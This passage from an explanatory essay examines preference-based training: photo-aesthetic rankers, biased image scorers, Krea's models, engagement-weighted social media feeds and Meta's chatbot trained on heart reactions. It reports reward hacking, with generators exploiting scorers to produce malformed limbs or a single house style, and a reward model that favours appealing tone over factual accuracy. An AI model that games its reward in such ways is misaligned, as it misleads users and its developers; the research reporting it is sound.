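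EyeEm counted around 4 billion possible triplets and trained on more than 60 million of them. It chose them partly by keywords that software had detected in the photos, which probably put pictures of similar subjects together. If so, the network would mostly have compared portraits with portraits and learned less about which subjects the curators liked.

The triplet loss is based on the assumption that good photos belong close together. A misty landscape and a harshly lit street scene may both be excellent, but when they are the two good photos in a triplet, training pulls them towards each other unless the margin is already satisfied. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need this assumption, since it only requires the better photo to have the higher score. The triplet loss also doesn't rank one good photo above another, which a marketplace with many good photos often has to do.

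### The 80% cut in curation time

EyeEm used the model's ranking to promote photographers in its discovery feed and to put attractive photos higher in search results. To test the ranking, it timed its in-house curators as they selected photos from lists in the model's order and in the site's default order. Shaji reports that the model reduced curation time by 80%.

EyeEm's own curators both taught the model and evaluated it, so the test measured how well the model matched their taste. It could not show whether buyers or ordinary members would prefer the same photos. Shaji mentions that EyeEm could add sales data to the model. Doing so might well have led to different choices, since someone who needs a photo for a brochure may not need it to tell a strong story.

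Even a fairly inaccurate ranking can save a lot of time. Suppose a curator needs 20 photos and 2% of the pictures meet her standard. In random order, she would have to look through about 1,000. If the model raises the share of acceptable photos near the top to 10%, she needs to look through only 200, which is 80% fewer, though she still rejects nine out of ten. That saving is valuable to a company that pays curators, but this level of accuracy would not justify letting the model choose without them.

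EyeEm used the model without curators in The Roll, a free app that scored the photos on a user's phone. Nobody had asked these users what they wanted from their photos, and many people keep a picture because of who is in it. Shaji acknowledged that technology could not replace personal taste.

### Aesthetic scorers in image generators

Developers of image generators use similar models, called aesthetic scorers, and their choice of scorer affects what the generators produce. One of the most widely used is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built in 2022. It takes an image's coordinates from CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space, and predicts the rating from 1 to 10 that people would give the image. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* traces the predictor's training data to three sources.

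| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of the photo contest site DPChallenge | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Another scorer, PickScore, learns from people's choices between two images generated from the same prompt. ImageReward and HPSv2 also learn from human preferences.

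Developers mainly use these scorers to filter training images, to pick the highest-scoring of several generated pictures, or to provide a reward in further training. Filtering can be very selective. LAION published a set of about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, and only about 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION's filtered data.

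A scorer trained on many people's ratings can still depend heavily on one person's taste. Most images in the two smaller datasets had only one rating. Schuhmann also chose the predictor's design by looking at its results, and he weighted each dataset according to what he called his "subjective taste".

### Krea's case against pooled taste

Krea, which makes image-generation tools, blamed such scorers for part of the "AI look". Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes this look as waxy skin, overly smooth textures and generic compositions. Krea made this argument when it released FLUX.1 Krea [dev], a model it developed with the German company Black Forest Labs. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* dates the release to July 31, 2025.

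Krea claimed in a post, which LoraAI's *FLUX 1 Krea* reproduces, that LAION-Aesthetics gives high scores to images of women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright pictures. Krea considered scorers useful for removing bad images but thought that developers who used them to find the best ones would build these biases into their generators. It also pointed out that many scorers are versions of CLIP that process images at only 224 by 224 pixels. That is about 5% of the pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image, so these scorers may be unable to tell waxy skin from skin with pores.

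Krea's second argument was that developers should not combine different people's tastes. It gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A generator could learn either style from that user's choices, but Krea argued that training on both users' choices together would satisfy neither. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a technical note that summarises Krea's findings, lists simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and less varied colour as the results of mixing tastes.

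This could happen under the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose each of these users ranks her own style first, a compromise between the two styles second, and the other user's style last. If both always choose according to their rankings, every pair of styles gets one vote each way, so a reward model gives all three styles the same reward. It can then learn only from preferences the users share, such as a mild liking for bright light. Policy optimisation would make the pictures brighter without giving either user more of the style she wanted.

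The compromise can also win outright if the users' choices are less predictable. Suppose each user's reward is 1 higher for her own style than for the compromise, and 2 higher for the compromise than for the other style. The compromise then beats fashion photography 27% of the time with the fashion lover and 88% of the time with the other user, or 57.5% overall. If the two gaps are swapped, it wins only 42.5% of the time. Pooled choices therefore favour the compromise when people dislike other styles more strongly than they prefer their own to something in between. Krea's argument is plausible for such people, but it doesn't hold for averaging in general.

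To address this, Krea picked a style and trained towards it. Black Forest Labs supplied a flexible base model designed for further training, which Krea fine-tuned on a curated set of images. Krea found that fewer than a million images were enough for a strong improvement if they were very good. In the last stage, it used preference data gathered internally from labellers who knew the style it wanted. Krea did not extend its objection to features such as anatomy and legible text, where there is a right answer and more data from more people helps.

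### Independent tests of the scorers

Krea had a commercial interest in criticizing other models. Independent researchers have since tested several scorers, and their results support some of Krea's claims better than others.

The claim about women has some support. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* compared the captions of images in LAION's dataset that scored above and below 6.5. Captions that mentioned women were more common in the high-scoring group than chance would predict, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. This is only an association, which might arise, for instance, because images with captions about women are more often professional portraits.

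*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested a related bias by scoring images of faces with several models. PickScore and three other preference-trained models gave higher scores to more attractive faces, as human raters did. The bias was weakest in ImageReward and disappeared when the researchers gave that model a caption written by a language model. They suggest that the rating instructions may be responsible, since ImageReward's instructions put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference. If so, developers could reduce the bias by changing the question they ask raters, without looking for raters with better taste.

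The effects can be much larger when a developer optimises for a score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts an image, so that the finished image scored higher. Optimising for PickScore increased the rate of sexualised or otherwise unsafe images by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects. Optimising for ImageReward or HPS turned more than 80% of images of Black people into images that a classifier labelled as White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images labelled female into images labelled male, so not all scorers are biased towards women.

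The evidence on blur is mixed. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) altered 210 real photos of faces in controlled steps and measured how the scores changed. Blurring a photo lowered its LAION-Aesthetics score, and the effect was about six times as large as that of changing skin lightness. Strong blur raised PickScore's scores, which Xu considers a mild sign of reward hacking. These results don't contradict Krea's claim about LAION-Aesthetics and blurred backgrounds, because Xu blurred the whole picture rather than just the background behind a sharp face.

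Xu's experiment also shows that such a test can easily mislead. On 54 computer-generated portraits, LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores to darker skin. On the real photos, it gave higher scores to lighter skin, but by a much smaller margin. Xu attributes most of the first result to differences in how the generator renders light and dark skin. On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore mainly gave lower scores to altered photos, whether the skin had been lightened or darkened.

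*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) also supports Krea's complaint about brightness, though with a different scorer. It studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. Training an inpainting model called BrushNet with HPSv2 as the reward produced pictures with excessively bright lighting, too much detail and unnaturally vivid colours. The effect depended on the model being trained, and HPSv2 worked better for another model whose output was plainer. Combining several scorers gave more balanced results with both models. Pooling can therefore help when scorers differ because of their individual errors, while Krea's objection applies when judges differ in taste.

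*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* used the LAION-Aesthetics predictor to score 81,444 works from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic Paris street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Pablo Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. The researchers concluded that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

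They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, nearly all of them paintings, prints and photographs by western or Japanese artists, and none came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. The researchers describe this as an imperial gaze, but acknowledge that a preference for flat, realistic pictures may be part of the cause. It seems to be a large part, since only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, and none of 30,011 from the Greek and Roman collection did. A developer who filtered training images at 6.5 would remove almost all of the museum's images.

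A scorer can also conflict with a user's explicit request. *Position* (2025) tested requests for deliberately unconventional or unattractive images. Reward models gave low scores to images that followed these requests, and generators often produced conventionally beautiful ones instead. Historically important artworks scored far below AI-generated images. If a user asks for an ugly picture and a pretty one scores highly, the score is a faulty proxy for what she wants.

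These studies tested public scorers, not the private models that EyeEm and Krea trained on their own judges' choices. They show that the common scorers have serious biases, but they do not show that a scorer trained on the choices of a selected group would have fewer.

### What changed with Krea 2

Krea released its next model, Krea 2, in May 2026. In a post about the release, Krea (2026) complained that most image models return something polished and safe when users want a particular style. Lee, Millon and colleagues give the fullest account of the new method in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, which Krea published that June. Krea had previously wanted to give its model one distinctive look, but now aimed to cover many styles and let users choose among them.

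Lee and colleagues first changed the training images. They argue that aesthetic scorers may reject a blurry photo even when the blur is an artistic choice, so in the later stages of pretraining they used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images, never to give high-scoring images more weight. They also removed AI-generated images because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output.

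Krea still relied on chosen judges in the later stages. Its team fine-tuned versions of the model on small, hand-curated sets of images, each for a particular visual domain, and then merged them. For preference training, the team began with a large set of synthetic comparisons and finished with only human ones, made by in-house judges who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses.

The team then used these preferences to train an aesthetic reward model, and used reinforcement learning to train the image model to score higher on it. It also used separate rewards for following the request, legible text and correct structure. The reward for following the request splits each request into requirements that a model can check one by one. Optimising only for beauty and following the request had led to reward hacking, in which pictures looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed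 limbs. General-purpose AI judges often missed these faults, so the team trained a model specifically to detect them.

Lee and colleagues also describe a loss of variety in the prompt expander, a language model that turns a user's short request into a detailed description for the image generator. Reinforcement learning pushed it towards "a single safe, high-reward house style". The team added a reward for visual differences among images generated from the same request. When they reduced its weight too far, variety quickly disappeared again, so they kept the reward active throughout training.

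This result complicates Krea's earlier argument. Pooling incompatible tastes may produce bland images, but strong optimisation can reduce variety even when a company chooses its own rewards. If one style scores slightly higher than the others, a generator can maximise its reward by using that style every time. Choosing better judges changes which style scores highest, but the generator still needs a separate incentive to keep producing the others.

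Krea 2 also lets users supply reference images, mix their styles and set how strongly each one affects the result, so the style depends partly on the user's own taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* similarly recommends that scorers replace a universal beauty score with descriptive measures, such as how photorealistic an image is, and let people decide what they want.

### General preference tests of a chosen taste

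Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of the 2025 model, calls it "opinionated" but reports that in general preference tests it beat earlier open models and matched closed ones such as the company's own commercial FLUX1.1 [pro]. The announcement doesn't give the number of raters, the requests they saw or the margins.

If the claim is accurate, the model appealed to people beyond the narrow group of judges, and the group's taste may have been less unusual than the word "opinionated" implies. Many people probably dislike waxy skin and oversaturated textures, so a model that avoids them could please a broad audience without satisfying anyone's particular taste in art. In that case, much of the improvement could have come from better images and more careful labelling, which a larger and more varied group of judges might also have provided.

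The test can't separate these explanations, because FLUX.1 Krea and its rivals differed in their training images and methods as well as in their labellers. A fairer comparison would train two copies of the same base model on the same pairs of images, one with labels from a chosen group and the other with labels from a mixed group, and ask new raters to compare the images they produce. Lee and colleagues don't report such a comparison for Krea 2 either.

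Krea says Krea 2 ranks in the top ten of the text-to-image leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and second among independent labs. In the model's code repository, Krea claims first place among independent labs, perhaps because the two statements were written at different times. The leaderboard relies on votes from a general audience, so Krea was using pooled taste to show the success of a model it had trained to avoid pooled taste. Such votes may also have biases like those of the scorers, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* argues that attractive faces distort leaderboards too.

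An average result can also hide the disagreement that Krea's argument is about, just as an average rating can for a single photo. If a new model wins half of its comparisons with an older one, the raters may be split into two groups that each strongly prefer a different model. A company could then please both groups by offering both models, but it would have to break the results down by rater to see the split.

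## Social media feeds: reactions versus users' own stated preferences

EyeEm and Krea dealt with the weaknesses of popular taste by choosing their judges. Experts are less useful to a social media platform because they don't know which posts a particular user wants in her feed. The platform can instead ask the user herself what she wants. Her answer is a stated preference. Economists use the term revealed preference for what her behaviour, such as clicks, likes and comments, suggests she wants. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by behaviour.

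### From predicted reactions to one score

For each post it could show a user, a feed ranker estimates the probability that she will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

A post's score is a weighted sum of its predicted reactions, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this sum as the typical core of a feed algorithm, to which platforms often add hundreds of other terms. The paper draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. X, formerly Twitter, still uses this method. It published its current ranking code in January 2026, and the documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes the final score as a weighted combination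 of predicted reactions.

In an invented example, a ranker orders two posts, a friend's photo of a new bicycle and an accusation that the council is wasting money on cycle lanes. It predicts a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an emoji reaction for the photo, and a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reaction for the accusation. If a reaction counts the same as a like, the photo scores 0.21 and the accusation 0.15, so the photo comes first. If a reaction counts as five likes, the photo scores 0.25 and the accusation 0.35, so the order reverses. The posts tie when a reaction counts as 2.5 likes.

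Both orders use the same predictions, so even perfectly accurate predictions wouldn't show which order is right. Someone has to decide how many likes a reaction is worth. A platform might look for the weights that bring back the most users over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues explain that these weights are hard to estimate. Experiments have to be so large and long that a platform can test only a few combinations, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

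### Facebook's reaction weights

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reports that from 2017 the ranking algorithm counted each reaction as five likes. Facebook was trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger response than a like.

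A stronger response can be an unfavourable one. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although the algorithm would then show them similar posts more often.

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article that draws on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the points system Facebook used to measure the change's success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being, but internal memos also gave falling engagement as a reason. In tests that August, time on the platform fell, as Facebook had expected, but the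 decline in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved.

Publishers and political parties soon adapted to the new algorithm, an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher that depended on Facebook traffic, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

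In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed weighting some reactions less than others, but Facebook decided against doing so worldwide. One employee questioned whether anger was a bad sign, pointing out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

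Merrill and Oremus trace how the weights changed. The table gives the value of each reaction in likes.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In the bicycle example, the accusation would still come first at a weight of 4 but would drop below the photo at 1.5.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The article doesn't give the size of these effects. Facebook also changed other signals around that time, including no longer counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to game the system. The change to the angry reaction may therefore not explain all of the improvement.

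Some commentators thought the coverage exaggerated the role of anger. The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) pointed out that "love" had the same extra weight as "angry" and that users clicked it 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a less common emoji plausibly shows stronger interest than a like. The point about scale is fair, since users also clicked "like" 63 billion times a week. Even at five likes each, angry reactions would have supplied under 2% of the combined weight of likes, loves and angers. But a small share can still decide which of two posts comes first, and angry reactions were concentrated on the political and health posts that worried Facebook's researchers.

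Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told the Post that the company was working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed.

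Facebook's own surveys gave mixed results. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the summer of 2018 many users felt their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment from the same year in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. The experiment is better evidence of the ranking's effect because it had a comparison group, but the effect was very small.

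### Whether Twitter users wanted the tweets chosen for them

People may react to a post they would rather not have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter by asking users about individual tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users through a crowd-working site. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and hid those tweets during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They used this chronological list as the baseline because it reflects whom people choose to follow but doesn't depend on predicted reactions.

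Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged whether it was hostile to their own side or their opponents, and how it made them feel about each. As with likes, the judges were ordinary users, but they answered specific questions about every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past.

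The table shows how tweets chosen by the algorithm differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
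| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed normal distributions with equal spread, a random tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. The algorithm did slightly better than the chronological list overall at giving readers what they said they wanted, but among political tweets, readers would prefer its choice only about 45% of the time. The algorithm made readers a little happier as well as angrier.

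The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats. The audit covered only one period and couldn't show whether the changes in how readers felt about their opponents lasted. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

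### Ranking by the answers instead

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the same tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then took the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, and it made readers happier.

Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences made the feed less partisan mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. A platform that adopted this ranking could give people more of what they already agree with. A variant broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side,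 but it added a goal that didn't come from the users' answers.

The side effect may depend on which groups are involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier Facebook study by Agan and co-authors, which found that ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may be more willing to say they want to see less of their political opponents than less of another race or religion.

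The experiment had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected by the algorithm. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The experiment also used each person's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict answers for nearly every post. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers. Under the normal distribution used earlier for photos, choosing the post with the highest predicted answer would achieve only a fifth of the gain from choosing the post with the highest actual answer.

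### Likes and replies compared with people's values

Some reactions may match stated preferences better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 US users of X said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024, using a language model to label the posts. Users' own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a replication found a slight positive match for Republicans.

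The posts that people liked tended to fit their values, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans. Reposts fitted even better. Replies were the exception, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An early reading of the 2023 document behind that figure, quoted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, put the gap at twice that size.

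On this evidence, likes may be a fairly good signal of what people value in a feed, and the heavier weight on replies may cause more of the harm. The link is unproven, because the study is correlational and its data on personal reactions covered only 961 events from 149 people. People's general values are also an imperfect guide to which posts they want to see.

### Putting a question in the feed

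Platforms collect stated preferences mainly through short surveys about a single post. The like button is always available, but platforms show the survey only to a random sample of users on a random sample of posts, which reduces the influence of the small group who react most often. The survey question can also be more precise than a like, which users give for many reasons.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses a viewer survey to help rank short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It gets thousands of answers a day, far fewer than the billions of likes. To cover videos without answers, Meta's engineers trained a small model that estimates how a viewer would answer from the main ranker's existing predictions and some new features.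 In effect, the survey answers help determine how much each predicted reaction counts, which Facebook had previously set largely by judgement. The ranker then modestly boosts videos with high estimates and demotes those with low ones.

When Facebook's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a match for someone's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Better ratings were expected because the model was designed to predict them. The rise in engagement is more informative because it suggests that stated and revealed preferences needn't conflict much, at least for entertainment videos. However, these figures come from Meta, which has an interest in presenting the change as a success.

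Surveys can be biased too. Suppose 80% of viewers are happy with a video, but only 2% of the happy viewers answer the survey, compared with 6% of the unhappy ones. Then 57% of the answers will be favourable. Meta weights survey answers to correct for people who don't respond, but weighting by age or country, for example, would help only if those traits explained who answered.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Participants in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues often got quite different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Many users also give a 4 or 5 to almost everything. YouTube has tried to spread answers out with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a company could search for an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting content it already wanted to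 demote.

Some platforms rely on controls that users have to find and press. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to Reels in October 2025, as reported in Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). On most platforms, only a few percent of people use any such control except following accounts. Rare signals can still be useful. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, yet a model that predicted dislikes raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

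A longer conversation may reveal more about what users want than a button or a form. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what people wanted, and 48% of participants preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, while 29% preferred the baseline. When participants used a structured manual method instead, they split almost evenly, 33% to 28%. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young US adults design news feeds for imagined people with particular values, and concluded that stated preferences are a promising complement to engagement. However, people may choose more high-minded news for an imagined reader than they would read themselves.

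### The argument for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, partly because people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. A user may say in a survey that she wants more foreign news and then skip it every evening. Her answer could reflect a real wish that the feed makes hard to act on, or only the kind of person she would like to be, and the survey can't show which.

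Long experiments give some support to ranking by behaviour. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) argues that platforms care mainly about whether people keep coming back, and treat clicks and likes as a means to that end. Users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more often than users with chronological ones. When researchers gave people partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively, though the normal feeds used quality filters as well as predicted engagement.

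Yet a ranking change can affect users' behaviour one way over a few weeks and the opposite way over years. Facebook removed some of its quality terms, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Ranking only by immediate reactions would have kept the clickbait, and YouTube might have restored the tabloid videos if it had ended its test after three weeks.

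Even years of return visits don't show whether people are glad they came back. Platforms can ask users about their overall satisfaction or well-being, but large changes in ranking have usually moved these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A platform would need answers from about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual significance level.

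## Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions

Social media platforms use reactions to choose among posts that people have already written, whereas a chatbot trained on reactions learns to write messages that earn them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, this way in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used both the hearts that users gave its messages and rewards built from the judgements of annotators, who are paid to label or compare answers.

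### Whether annotators represent users

In standard RLHF, annotators compare answers under written guidelines. Han and colleagues' strongest argument is that this optimises for preferences that researchers have defined, while real users have their own goals, circumstances and values. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to make up with her sister after a quarrel. An annotator told to favour thorough answers may prefer a list of eight tips, when the woman wanted two warm sentences to send. Hiring more annotators would not help, because they would all follow the same guidelines.

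Whether this is a fault depends on what the annotators are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time for, supply evidence about facts or a community's views, or decide with some authority on the public's behalf. An annotator who applies a company's rule against dangerous medical advice doesn't need to share users' wishes. But the person who asked a question knows something the annotator doesn't about whether the answer suited them. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. Meta's design partly does this by keeping annotators for helpfulness and safety and adding users for satisfaction.

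Heart reactions don't necessarily represent users as a whole either. Coyne argues that a pool of judges can stand in for a population if the pool is representative, but the people who leave hearts are self-selected.

Annotators' labels are also an imperfect standard for checking the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer annotation questions without a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

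### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users could press and hold a message and select a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative, available in large numbers and linked to long-term satisfaction. To assess long-term satisfaction, they looked at retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They used a logistic regression to relate retention to first-day reactions, controlling for the number of prompts the user had sent and other factors.

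| First-day signal | Odds ratio for retention, per 10-point rise in the signal |
|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds of retention are the probability that a user stays divided by the probability that she leaves. If 30% of users stay, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.08 gives 0.46, which means 31.6% stay. All three links were statistically significant, but the paper gives no margins of error, so hearts' lead over thumbs-up may not be reliable.

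Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so a change of ten percentage points would be very large. The largest rise Han and colleagues later achieved was 0.028 percentage points. If the regression measured hearts per message, a rise of that size would correspond to about 0.02% higher odds of retention.

Even that figure is based on the assumption that hearts cause people to stay. More plausibly, people who already enjoy the chatbot both leave hearts and come back, in which case getting more hearts from them might not improve retention.

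Users rarely volunteer praise in their messages either. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 messages that users had sent after a chatbot's answer. About 82% contained no clear feedback, only 1% were positive, and 17% gave negative feedback, which a heart reaction cannot record.

The rare hearts also clustered in conversations that involved emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations or personal writing. Someone who gets a working spreadsheet formula probably pastes it in without leaving a heart, so the data contain less information about what makes that kind of answer good.

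### A model that predicts hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a message would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so they built a set of one million examples in which 10% had a heart. For each example, the model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, received up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt and the chatbot's response, with a yes/no label for the heart. Including so many messages with hearts inflates the predictions, so a predicted 10% corresponds to roughly 0.1% in live traffic, but it needn't change which messages score higher.

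On 5,000 later conversations, the model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scores a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. Because hearts are so rare, a high score is still weak evidence that a message received one. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff that caught half the messages with hearts would also catch about 7% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would select 500 with hearts and about 71,000 without.

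The researchers also checked whether a model can learn to rank answers to the same prompt from yes/no labels on separate conversations. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. This supports using yes/no labels, but these labels came from annotators who had compared two answers, so the experiment didn't test labels from users who choose which messages to react to.

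Han and colleagues' most impressive result was a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's scores and changes in the heart rate during A/B tests on live traffic. They compared ten versions of the chatbot, averaging each version's scores on 10,000 fixed prompts. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Before releasing a version, Meta could use such a model to check whether it is likely to get fewer hearts.

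None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation alone couldn't show that the predictions would stay accurate for models trained on them. They did stay fairly accurate. In two versions later trained on the predicted score, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, and the rate of hearts from live users rose by 9.7% and 28%.

A perfect predictor of hearts would give a high score to any message that attracts them, whether or not it benefited the user. P[Love] was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses, even though users gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. A user who has to ask a question often can't tell a right answer from a confident wrong one, so her heart reaction reflects only what she believes. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

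### Three mixes of rewards

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each weighting three rewards differently. The rewards were a helpfulness score based on annotators' pairwise comparisons, a safety score based on expert annotators' labels of unsafe answers, and P[Love]. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. A KL penalty limited how far the model moved from its starting point.

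| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness weight | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Safety weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
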